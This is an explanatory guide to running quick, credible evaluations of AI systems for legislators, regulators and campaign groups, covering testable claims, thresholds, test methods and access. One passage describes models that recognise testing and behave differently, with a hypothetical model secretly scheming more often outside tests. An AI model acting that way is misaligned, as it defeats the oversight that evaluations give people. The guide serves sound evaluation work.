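# Rapid AI evaluations for policymakers and civil society: how to answer urgent questions quickly and credibly

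## What a rapid AI evaluation is and who asks for one

A rapid AI evaluation is a test of an AI system whose deadline is set by a decision, usually days to a few weeks away. For example, a legislature may be about to vote, a regulator may have to decide whether to open a case, or a charity may want to know before the weekend whether a chatbot does what a newspaper says it does. Evaluators give the system questions or tasks, grade its replies and report the result while it can still affect the decision. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, or chatbots and other products built on them.

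Health researchers have worked to such deadlines for much longer, and even they have no agreed definition. Ellins, Daniel and Sidhu (2025), in *We can evaluate rapidly, but should we?*, report that studies under the label "rapid" have taken anything from six days to three years. The fifteen researchers and funders they interviewed did broadly agree on why a study has to be rapid. Either an outside event such as a political or funding cycle fixes the date, or the service under study is changing so quickly that a late finding would be out of date. Both reasons apply to AI. (One interviewee would have preferred "proportionate evaluation", which sounds less slapdash.)

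### Audits, research studies and developers' own tests

The word "evaluation" has no settled definition. In August 2026 the American standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was still inviting comments on what AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification mean, in its consultation on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines it more narrowly in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), as a set of tasks for a model. Rapid work nearly always fits the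 narrower definition, because there is no time to examine an organisation.

An audit examines the organisation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party reviews an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audits they want for leading AI companies would draw on governance records and staff interviews. The sixteen experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how people test AI models, disagreed about how evaluation and audit relate. Two treated evaluation as part of audit and two others treated audit as part of evaluation, though there was wider agreement that audits cover more ground. A rapid evaluation can show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, while an audit can examine whether the company's managers knew about it.

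Unlike rapid evaluators, researchers running a full study can set their own timetable and wait for the outcomes they care about. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's immediate output (how often is the answer accurate?) from its longer-term effects on people (do AI assistants improve the quality of work?). A fortnight's testing can rarely measure those longer-term effects because, as one health researcher told Ellins and colleagues, nobody can report a change in an outcome that has not had time to change. A rapid evaluation of a homework chatbot can count its algebra mistakes this week, but it can't show whether pupils will know less algebra by the summer.

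Developers also test their own models before release, usually with far better access than any outsider gets, but they want to sell those models. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who controls which systems are tested, what questions testers may ask and whether the findings are published. Rapid evaluations for policymakers tend to be fairly independent by these criteria, but the evaluators have less access to the models than developers do.

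### Models, products and the vocabulary of testing

A chatbot app includes filters and tools as well as a model. In the arrangement that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, a filter may first block or rewrite the user's message. The model then composes a reply, perhaps with help from a search engine or a calculator, and another filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The company can change the filters and tools without changing the model, so the same question can get different answers in the phone app and through the programming interface that software developers use. A politician who asks about a chatbot nearly always means the app that constituents have on their phones. Tests of the model through the programming interface are often quicker to automate, but they examine a slightly different system.

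A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare models. For tasks that take more than one reply, the tester runs the model in a harness (often called a "scaffold"), software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. The same model can get quite different scores in different harnesses.

Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts. How much a test needs depends on the concern behind it. If the concern is that a determined criminal could get help from a model, one failed attempt with a plain prompt is very weak evidence that they couldn't. Ingenious prompts are a distraction when the concern is what a pensioner reads on her phone. The International Network similarly says that elicitation need only aim for the level relevant to what the tester wants to measure,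 not the upper limit of what a model can do.

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim someone draws from it. The network's guidance separates construct validity (whether the test measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). A chatbot might do very well on multiple-choice questions about housing law and still mislead a tenant who leaves out important facts.

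Finally, an evaluator's access can range from typing into the public app to inspecting the numbers inside the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internals. A campaign group can rarely hope for more than black-box access, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, is all that most outside evaluators have.

### Four kinds of request

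The requests come from different places and on different clocks. As far as one can generalise from how the institutions work, they look roughly like this:

| Who asks | Usual clock | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator before a vote | One to four weeks | How often do the AI tutors in state schools mark a correct answer wrong? |
| A regulator after a complaint | Days for a first look, weeks for anything that will support formal action | Does a companion chatbot still give a self-declared 13-year-old the advice that her parents complained about? |
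| A campaign group during a controversy | A day or two to about a week, while the press is still interested | Does an image generator still produce fake nudes of real people after the company's announced fix? |
| A government before or just after a model's release | Days to a few weeks on either side of the launch | Can the new model help an amateur break into a hospital's network? |

The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked policymakers' and regulators' possible uses of evaluations by how workable each was in 2024. Gathering exploratory evidence for policy came first, then investigating a particular model or company, and last requiring a test before a model goes on sale. The less workable uses also have higher stakes. An approximate answer is enough for a committee that wants a rough idea of an error rate, but a regulator may have to defend its answer against the company's lawyers.

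The government's request is the most awkward fit for a rapid evaluation. Several of the health researchers told Ellins and colleagues that rapid evaluation is poorly suited to high-stakes questions, usually citing patient safety. Testing for dangerous capabilities before a launch is about as high-stakes as testing gets, yet the launch date still sets the deadline. Still, Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. A quick test that finds a fault is useful even if it misses others, but finding no faults is much weaker evidence. The British institute said early on, in a passage that the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

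Campaign groups have a different difficulty. A group in the middle of a public fight will struggle to look impartial, however careful its work, so its methods have to persuade people who already distrust it. Bogen argues that highly independent testing, with no limits on what testers may examine or how they describe it, is necessary to reveal relevant risks and to create outside pressure on companies, but she has impartial testers in mind.

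### What waiting costs

Waiting for a proper study instead of running a quick test creates two problems, which Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) name in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. Evaluation lag is the time between a technology becoming available and credible evidence about it becoming available. Intervention drift is the change in the technology during that time, as the company updates the model, the interface or the safeguards. A sound study of an earlier version can therefore provide little evidence about the one people now use.

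Harrison and colleagues' own example is quick by the standards of education research. English secondary-school pupils were randomly assigned to revise science for four weeks either with an AI tutor called Medly or in their usual way. The Medly group scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the final test. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional because Medly's maker paid for the evaluation and only 644 of the 929 pupils who began took the final test. They add that the result concerns one configuration of the product at one point in its development.

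A model can change while its name stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that the name "GPT-4" covered a series of dated versions of OpenAI's model, three of them between March and November 2023. Between the March and June versions, accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. These versions are old now, and one unusual arithmetic task proves little about the model's general quality, but the result shows how far a measured score can move in three months under the same name.

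Lag is easier to measure across a whole field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 publications. In those from the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family named was on average about eighteen months old (6.08 quarters). That average had grown by roughly three and a half months a year since 2023, even though researchers kept moving to newer models. Had they kept to the 2023 mix of model families, it would have reached almost 33 months. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" only while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, even a model that led the field on its release would probably no longer count as frontier by the time the typical medical paper about it appeared.

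Some of this delay arises before publication starts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) compared the models in thousands of papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. That figure relies on estimated test dates. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a score for the model, the gap was 3.52 points, so there is a lag, but its size is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of testing, so a legislator's adviser reading one of the others can't tell how out of date it is.

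An update does not make all earlier evidence about a product obsolete. Harrison and colleagues think that interfaces and models change quickly, functions such as feedback on a pupil's answer change more slowly, and the teaching purpose behind them changes more slowly still, so evidence about the slower parts stays useful for longer. To get results quickly without loosening standards, they propose running short randomised trials repeatedly as the product changes.

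### What haste costs

Norman, Mason and colleagues (2022) write in *Approaches to enabling rapid evaluation of innovations in health and social care* that a study takes more time and money the wider its scope and the better its protection against invalid conclusions. They found few studies that compared rapid methods with slower ones, so it is hard to say how much a study loses when it is done quickly. Ellins and colleagues mention one such comparison, in which a fast and a slow analysis of the same qualitative data gave largely overlapping results, though the fast one had less depth. That is mildly encouraging, but the comparison does not cover mistakes a hurried team might make while collecting the data. Evaluators of AI have even less to guide them. The International Network lists many good practices but does not say which ones an evaluator short of resources should put first.

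Working quickly can make an evaluation less precise, valid or clear, and each problem needs a different fix. Precision depends on the number of questions. If a chatbot gets 6 out of 40 questions wrong, the error rate in the sample is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to about 29%. If it gets 60 out of 400 wrong, the range narrows to roughly 12% to 19%. Evaluators can fix this by asking more questions or, if there's no time, they can report the range.

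Adding more questions of the same kind does not make a test more valid. If all 400 are tidy exam questions and real users type half-sentences with the key fact missing, another thousand exam questions will make the result more precise but won't make it more relevant, so the tester has to change the questions. The health researchers worried about the same problem in their own field, where teams in a hurry recruit the hospitals that are easiest to reach and measure whatever the existing data record. Questions are easy to add to an automated test, so testers can be tempted to treat every weakness as a shortage of data.

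The results of a sound test can still be reported unclearly. A minister may understand "wrong 15% of the time" as "15% of users get wrong information", which is a different claim and quite possibly false. More data or better questions won't prevent this, so someone has to rewrite the sentence, preferably after seeing how a person outside the team misreads it.

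## Turning an urgent policy question into one that can be tested in time

Requests for evidence rarely arrive as questions that a test could answer. A minister's office may ask whether AI tutors are safe, or a charity may ask whether a chatbot is biased. Such questions are easiest to reword before testing begins. A team that starts testing straight away may discover a week later that it has measured something nobody planned to act on.

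### From a request to a testable claim

Evaluators should begin by asking who is deciding what, and by when. The results are often needed before the official decision date. If committee members get their papers three days before a vote, for example, the test has to be finished by then.

Next they write down the claim that would change the decision, as a single sentence that could turn out to be false. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, separates what a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. "Safe" is an abstraction, but a tester can check the claim "The tutor marks more than 5% of correct algebra answers as wrong" by counting.

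The sentence should contain only one claim. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends splitting compound claims until every step is visible. For example, "The tutor makes mistakes, so pupils fall behind" combines a claim about the tutor's errors with a claim about their effect on pupils.

Very broad questions need to be split into smaller ones. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, think it somewhat irrelevant whether a model is "good" at foreign policy. They would divide a foreign ministry's work into bounded tasks, test the AI on those, and leave people to combine the pieces. A tester could then check, for example, whether a model summarises a draft treaty without dropping a clause. But *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems* warns that quick surveys of research can ask questions so narrow that the findings no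 longer inform the decision. To guard against this, evaluators can ask the person who made the request what they would do if the answer were yes, and what they would do if it were no. If that person would do the same thing either way, the evaluators need a different question.

The threshold also has to be set before the results are known. Otherwise, people will call a result of 8% alarming or low depending on whether they already wanted a new rule. The decision maker should choose the threshold, because it is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, but the evaluators can warn that the planned test is too small to distinguish 5% from 6%.

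*When benchmark inferences do not compose* also recommends keeping the empirical claim separate from the decision. An error rate above 5% is a finding, but whether it justifies a new rule also depends on what the rule would cost. If the error rate could plausibly be on either side of the threshold, the result is inconclusive and is no evidence that the system is fine, so everyone should agree beforehand what will happen in that case. Before seeing any results, the evaluators record these agreements in an analysis plan, a dated statement of what they will test, count and report. *Lessons learnt* describes similar advice from Cochrane, the international organisation known for its reviews of medical evidence. Cochrane advises reviewers who are short of time to settle the scope with the people who have a stake in the answer and then write a protocol.

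Somebody may already have the answer, so it is worth spending an afternoon looking. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking of any published result what the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. They apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer questions like those, but very little evidence of the general "reasoning" that some developers infer from it. Evaluators should also find out which version of the system the testers used and when, although Gringras found that most papers leave out the date. Sometimes the search turns up almost nothing. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records on AI and related subjects and identified 12 relevant papers.

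The evaluators can then run the test, narrow the question or decline. They usually narrow it by testing one product instead of five, or by limiting the test to one language or one type of harm. They should decline when the only test they can finish in time would answer a different question. They can still tell the committee what a proper study would need and when its results could be ready.

### What each kind of claim needs

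How long a question takes to answer depends mostly on the kind of claim being tested. The examples below use an invented city chatbot that advises tenants, and the timings are rough judgements for a small team with black-box access.

| Kind of claim | Example | In two days? | In two weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the system can do something, or has done it at least once | It has told a tenant to ignore a court summons | Yes, if a tester gets one clear case | Yes, including harder tasks |
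| Rate: how often it does something under stated conditions | More than 5% of its answers about eviction are wrong | A rough figure on a narrow topic | Usually |
| Comparison: one system, version or date differs from another | It has made more errors since Monday's update | Only if the difference is large | Often, if both versions are still available |
| Absence: it cannot do something, or does it too rarely to matter | It never invents a legal deadline | No | No, though testers can report what they tried |
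| Cause: using it changes an outcome | It helps tenants to fill in forms more accurately | No | Occasionally, if the effect appears within one sitting |
| Long-term effect: use changes people or institutions over time | Tenants who rely on it stop going to advice centres | No | No |

Claims that a system can do something are the quickest to test because one success settles them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a success conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much. Finding the most that a system can do doesn't take a large sample either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only measuring average performance requires one, and that in a small test a person can step in when the system meets an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. The claim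 then has to mention that help. But a screenshot of the chatbot telling a tenant to ignore a summons is no evidence that it often does so, and in a public controversy people easily move from the claim that it happened once to the claim that it happens often.

A rate is less informative when the conditions behind it aren't stated. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect similar performance on other questions from the same set. Whether the result applies more broadly depends on how well the set represents real tasks. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) complain that people who quote figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers in which a model makes things up) rarely explain 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions.

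Testing a comparison claim requires two rates, measured with the same questions asked in the same way. Because each rate has its own uncertainty, a comparison tends to need more data than a single rate does. If the company has withdrawn the older version, evaluators can't make the comparison unless somebody kept its earlier answers. Claims that a model cannot do something are even harder to test, because such a claim is "only as good as the effort spent asking" (*What Lies Beyond Perception*, 2026).

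Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existence claims still hold, at least for the conditions of the test, but rate claims become weaker. A rate that is below a safety limit in the test can be above it elsewhere. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, well under a limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often outside the test, the real rate is 25%. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect such reversals mainly for behaviour that a model could suppress, such as deception, so this is a bigger problem for a government testing for dangerous conduct than for a charity checking advice about eviction.

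To find out whether an AI system causes an effect, researchers generally have to assign people at random to use it or do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that observing who does better isn't enough, because employees who take up an AI tool may simply be more motivated than those who don't. The guidelines also set a stricter significance level for new causal claims (0.005 instead of the customary 0.05), which requires more participants. Under the guidelines, even a study that meets this standard is evidence about only one specific configuration. The trial of the Medly tutor needed four weeks of revision before researchers could measure any results.

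Long-term effects take even longer to test. Schwartz and Waters distinguish evidence about what a model can do in principle, about what happens in a particular setting, and about effects that accumulate across organisations and over time. Whether employees lose important skills by relying on a tool is a question of the third kind, and researchers need long field studies to answer it. A rapid evaluator who gets such a question should decline it or offer to test something related that can be tested sooner, such as whether the tool's answers contain errors that an employee would have to catch.

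### When a quick answer beats waiting

A quick test will usually be wrong more often than a slow one. Whether this is a reason to wait depends on the cost of an error and the cost of the delay. It makes sense to act on the quick test if

(chance of error with the quick test − chance of error with the slow test) × loss from an error < cost of delay.

Suppose the quick test leads to the wrong decision 20% of the time and the slow one 5% of the time. A wrong decision does 100 units of harm, in invented units, and a three-month delay does 30. Acting now raises the chance of error by 15 percentage points, which adds 15 units of expected harm. That is less than the harm from delay, so acting now is better. If the measure is hard to reverse, so that a wrong decision does 300 units of harm, the expected harm added by acting now rises to 45 and waiting is better. The two options are equal when a wrong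 decision does 200 units of harm.

Legislators can therefore affect whether acting or waiting is better by revising the measure. If a one-year expiry date cuts the loss from an error from 300 to 150, the expected loss from acting falls to 22.5, and acting during the slow study is again better than waiting for its results.

The calculation makes some large simplifications. It treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, but needlessly requiring a warning label might take a company a week's work, while wrongly leaving it off might lead to a tenant losing her home. When the harms are that unequal, it is better to work out each kind of error separately. The calculation also assumes that the product doesn't change. If an update during those three months raises the slow study's chance of misleading the decision maker from 5% to 15%, the quick test adds only 5 percentage points to that chance.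 Even if an error means a loss of 300, the expected loss from acting is then 15.

Waiting is also pointless unless somebody is doing the slow study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to gather. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers respond to disagreement between experts by getting evidence produced faster. A committee that decides to wait should therefore commission the study on the same day.

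### How often shortcuts change the answer in medicine

The weak point in the calculation is that the error rates of 20% and 5% are made up. Health researchers have tried to measure something similar for surveys of published evidence. A systematic review tries to find every relevant study on a question. A rapid review takes shortcuts to finish in weeks or a few months. *Rapid Reviews*, a 2026 tutorial, describes Cochrane guidance that allows up to six months.

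In *Trading certainty for speed*, Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017) asked health officials and writers of clinical guidelines to compare a full review that took 18 months and was certain to be right with a rapid one that took three months and might be wrong. Respondents marked the largest chance of a wrong answer they would accept from the rapid review, on a scale from 0 to 50%. The 325 eligible respondents, out of 556 participants, gave a median of 10%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 5% to 15%. For a question about preventive drugs, the median was 6.5%. Some people chose 0 and some chose 50%, and the sample wasn't random, so the 10% is only a rough guide. Using it in the calculation above would mean treating a wrong decision as about ten times as bad as the delay, although nobody asked the respondents how bad they thought either would be.

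Whether real shortcuts meet that standard depends on what counts as a wrong answer. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) repeated the literature searches of 60 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened ways. When a search missed studies, they recalculated the results and asked the review's authors whether their conclusion would change. If a loss of certainty counted as a change, conclusions changed in 8% of reviews with the most thorough shortcut and in 27% with the worst, a search of a single database, Embase. With only 60 reviews, the true figure for the most thorough shortcut could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Opposite conclusions were much rarer, at about 2% when the searchers combined one database with another or with the reference lists of the studies they had found.

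More restrictive shortcuts change a review's results more. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019) simulated several shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews by removing the studies that each would have missed. It then recalculated the odds ratio, which measures how far a treatment changes the odds of an outcome. Using only studies listed in the medical database PubMed changed the odds ratio by 20% or more, or left no studies to calculate it from, in about a tenth of reviews. Using only the largest trial changed it by 30% or more in about a third. Searching only the previous five years missed every study in nearly half. The simulation couldn't show how many of these changes would have led to a wrong conclusion.

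How reliable a rapid review is also depends on its topic. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) compared nine rapid reviews, three on each of three topics, with full reviews. All six on cancer treatments reached the same conclusions as the full reviews, though with less certainty for one of the treatments. Of the three on whether unconditional cash payments improve health in poorer countries, only one did, and the other two found too little evidence to support any conclusion. Most policy questions about AI look more like the one about cash payments than the ones about cancer treatments. Users of rapid reviews already seem to be cautious. Those interviewed for *Fit for purpose* more often saw them as "placeholders" to guide further work than as a basis for final decisions.

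The 8% and 27% figures don't carry over directly to AI tests, which differ from literature searches in important ways. A shortened search draws on the same pool of studies as the full review, so researchers can compare the two. AI evaluators have very little comparable evidence. The errors are also different. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) followed up 47 of the same 60 reviews and explains that missing some studies at random makes a result less precise but doesn't push it in a particular direction. The results were consistent with this, as effects were neither consistently larger nor consistently smaller, and standard errors grew by only 2% to 6%. Even so, depending on the search, the effect reversed or became impossible to estimate in 6% to 13% of the reviews.

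Mistakes in a hurried AI test are seldom random. Tidily worded questions, for instance, tend to make the system look better than it is. A failed test is also harder to spot than a failed rapid review, because a badly designed chatbot test still produces a percentage. A review that finds no studies is visibly incomplete and, as Marshall and colleagues note, can prompt a fuller search.

Evaluators who don't know their error rates can instead calculate how much extra error would make acting on a quick test worse than waiting. If an error does 100 units of harm and delay does 30, acting is better unless the quick test adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of error. If an error does 300 units of harm, the limit is 10 points. A team can often make an honest guess at whether its shortcuts add that much error.

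### Choosing tests that policymakers will act on

Evaluators often choose a question before any policymaker has asked one. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk he gave as a fellow at the American think tank RAND, advises them to ask whether demonstrating a capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". They might then test a capability that isn't the most worrying in isolation, so long as it relates to policymakers' existing concerns and to action they can take, such as export controls. Wei also wants evaluators to tie results to a concrete account of the risk and to risk thresholds, because a number alone means little to a busy official.

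Wei doesn't discuss the objection that frightening demonstrations get more attention than reassuring ones. If many teams choose their tests this way, legislators will see mostly alarming results, which could give them a wrong overall picture even if every test is accurate. Teams that follow policymakers' existing priorities could also miss harms that no politician has thought of yet.

Defenders of Wei's approach could answer that no selection is neutral. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that researchers don't choose their problems at random, and it lists selective disclosure among the biases in the evidence. Companies decide which of their own tests to publish, presumably favouring reassuring results. The defenders would be right, but two opposite biases can't be relied on to cancel out.

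A better reply is that choosing a question is different from choosing an answer. Evaluators can reasonably pick a test because a decision depends on it, provided that either result would be useful and they promise in advance to publish whichever they get. If they would drop a reassuring result, they are campaigning. Wei's advice about risk thresholds also helps, because a dramatic demonstration is less misleading when its makers have to explain how it would lead to harm, and how much. Teams that try twenty capabilities and publicise one should also report the other nineteen. The objection is strongest against existence claims, where a team can keep testing until something makes headlines, and much weaker against a rate claim with a threshold that somebody else set beforehand.

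### The committee's question

Suppose a parliamentary committee will vote in ten working days on a rule for chatbot companies. Their chatbots would have to answer questions about voting procedure with a link to the election authority's guidance. The committee asks how often three popular assistants give voters wrong information about how to vote.

This is nearly a rate claim, but "wrong" could mean anything from a misspelt street name to a false deadline. The evaluators ask members what would change their votes, and members say they care about people who miss the registration date or arrive without the right identification. So the evaluators define a serious error as one that could stop a person who followed the answer from casting a valid vote. Members argue for thresholds between 1% and 10% and settle on 5%. The claim is now "When people ask this assistant common questions about how to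 vote in the coming election, more than 5% of its answers contain a serious error."

The evaluators will judge the claim separately for each assistant. Members agree to support the rule if the claim holds for at least one of the three, and to pass a version that expires after a year if the result is inconclusive. They also wanted to know whether bad answers reduce turnout, but the evaluators decline that question because it is about cause. Another member asks whether the assistants have improved since the last election. The evaluators find a test from that time, but it covered versions the companies have since withdrawn, and nobody kept the answers. They can reuse some of its questions, but its error rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. Settling all this takes the first of the ten days.

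## Choosing a test method and securing access

Once evaluators have a testable claim, they need a method that can support it and enough access to the system to use that method. They should settle both in the first day or two. A team that spends a week waiting for a company to reply may have no time left to test anything.

### From exam questions to trials with people

Wei describes the methods used at RAND as a ladder. Tests higher up more closely resemble how people would really use the system, but require more money, time and expertise.

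In a multiple-choice benchmark, a program sends the model a question with, say, four possible answers and checks which one the model picks. Marking is instant, and if the questions already exist, a tester can run thousands of them in an afternoon. But people rarely give a chatbot four answers to choose from, and a model that guesses will get about a quarter of the questions right.

With open-ended questions, the model writes its own answer, which is much closer to how people use chatbots. Deciding whether each answer is right takes a marking scheme and either human graders or an automated grader, a program that marks the answers. The extra work is worth it for most evaluations of what a chatbot tells the public.

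In a long task, the tester gives the model a goal that takes many steps and checks whether the model reaches it, alone or with some help. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Such tests can miss what a model can achieve with tools and several hours to work.

Long tasks can be cheap to run. In a test that Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2026, OpenAI's models had to break into the simulated network of a fictional company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra. Building the network took far more specialist effort. The institute worked on it with an American security company, and Britain's National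 Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Even so, a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. A team with a fortnight can use a complex task that somebody else has built and checked, but it probably shouldn't try to build one.

Randomised controlled trials with people provide the strongest evidence, and they can support a claim about cause. Researchers call such a trial a human uplift study when it tests how much a model adds to somebody's ability to do harm, such as making a biological weapon.

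Evaluators don't always need the most sophisticated method their resources allow. A team that spends two weeks on one lifelike task learns only about that task. Wei's team tests many models on many benchmarks because policymakers want an overview of the field, which would be impractical with resource-intensive methods. A long task may be more sophisticated than open-ended questions but less relevant if the claim is about answers to ordinary questions.

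### Probing, sampling and logs

Evaluators can also work without a fixed set of questions. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist tries to make the system fail and adapts to its replies. A housing lawyer, for example, might need only an afternoon to get a chatbot to invent an eviction deadline. This is often the quickest way to support an existence claim, and it helps a team decide which topics to test properly. It can't provide a failure rate, because the specialist is looking for failures. If 12 of the lawyer's 40 questions get bad answers, that 30% depends on her skill at finding failures as well as on the chatbot's quality.

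Some products also produce text that anyone can collect, such as the AI summaries above search results or a chatbot's posts on a social network. Evaluators can check a random sample of a bot's posts. These are real outputs, so nobody can object that the testers wrote unrealistic questions. The sample has to be random, though, so evaluators can't rely on screenshots that users shared because they found the output shocking.

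Logs are records of how people have used a product, sometimes including whole conversations. Reviewers can learn from them what people ask, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. Logs are hard to get because they are full of private information and usually belong to the company. A council that runs its own chatbot may be able to share its logs within days, but a campaign group asking a large developer is unlikely to get any.

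Correlations in logs are also easy to mistake for causes. In the trial of the Medly tutor, Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a pupil answered on the platform was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. Keen pupils may have both answered more questions and scored higher anyway, so Harrison and colleagues treat this result only as a reason for further trials.

The table compares these methods. The times are rough judgements for a small team that already has the access it needs.

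| Method | Time | Staff | Access needed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Hours with existing questions, days with new ones | A programmer, and an expert to check new questions | Programming interface | Rate or comparison, for questions of that kind |
| Open-ended questions | Three days to two weeks | A subject expert and at least two graders | Public product or programming interface | Rate or comparison, under stated conditions |
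| Long task | Days with an existing task, months to build a complex one | Engineers and a subject expert | Programming interface, with safeguards off if the concern is dangerous capability | Existence, and a success rate on that task |
| Controlled trial with people | Weeks to months | Researchers, a statistician and recruited participants | A version of the product that stays the same | Cause |
| Expert probing | Hours to days | One or more specialists | Public product | Existence |
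| Sampling live outputs | Days | Someone to collect them and an expert to check them | Public pages | Rate, for outputs from that period |
| Reviewing logs | Days to read, often weeks to obtain | An analyst, a subject expert and a lawyer | Records held by the company or public body | Rate in actual use |

Most teams should combine two of these methods. A day of probing followed by a week of open-ended questions is usually better than spending all eight days on either one.

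### Keeping a quick test sound

A team short of time can try to find out less, or keep an ambitious question and run a smaller study. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) takes the first approach. It draws on contributions from thirty experts and is mainly for organisations that build AI tools in low- and middle-income countries. The playbook divides evaluation into four levels, which cover whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think or do, and whether it improves their lives. For each level, it describes a "minimum viable evaluation", the most basic set of practices an organisation should follow.

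At the first level, the developers choose two or three criteria, including at least one about safety, and set a pass mark for each. They write at least 30 to 50 test items that represent important and varied uses of the system, and experts review the system's responses. A rapid evaluator can copy nearly all of this, using the decision maker's threshold instead of the pass mark.

Forty items may be enough for developers, who can fix the system when they find a bad answer and run the test again, but an outsider trying to estimate an error rate needs more. Even if a chatbot gets all 40 right, its true error rate could plausibly be around 7%, so a committee with a 5% threshold couldn't tell whether the chatbot meets it.

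The minimum gets more demanding at each level. At the second level, the developers automatically record whether people use the product and whether they come back, then test improvements on users. At the third, they combine a measure of behaviour with a short questionnaire, watch for at least one early sign of harm and check their results against something outside the product. At the fourth, they need a comparison group, a large enough sample and tight control over which version people use. Few teams could do that in two weeks. The levels are still useful to a team that can only manage the first, because they make it harder to claim that a tutor improves learning when the team has only shown that it is accurate.

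Harrison and colleagues take the second approach. They still ask a causal question and assign pupils at random, but they keep the trial short and narrow. Teachers ran the Medly trial in their own schools, and an online platform assigned the pupils, so neither the teachers nor the researchers chose who got the tutor. Pupils in the Medly group did one activity of about half an hour each week. The others spent the same time revising the same topic however they liked, sometimes with other digital platforms. At the end, everyone took a five-question test worth 35 marks, which an AI system marked and a teacher checked. After adjustment for earlier scores, the Medly group scored about 2.6 marks higher.

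When busy teachers run a short trial, data can go missing. About 28% of the Medly group and 33% of the other pupils missed the final test. If different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group, the comparison is less fair. Only six of the 39 teacher trials returned a survey about how the teachers had used the tutor, so it is hard to tell what the pupils experienced.

Harrison and colleagues would therefore treat the result of a first trial only as a signal and combine it with later results. An education ministry could keep a group of schools ready for such trials and have a result about a month after each request. A committee that starts recruiting schools ten days before a vote can't get a result in time.

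### What access changes

The same test questions can support different claims depending on how evaluators access the system. If they use the public product, they get the same filtered responses as users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits can keep the sample too small. Hidden capabilities matter to a government that fears criminals will get around the filters, but not to a charity that wants to know what a chatbot tells teenagers about dieting.

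Evaluators can work faster through a model's programming interface than through its app, and they can record the settings. Because the app may answer differently, they can put a tenth of their questions to both and compare. If the answers differ much, they should test the app.

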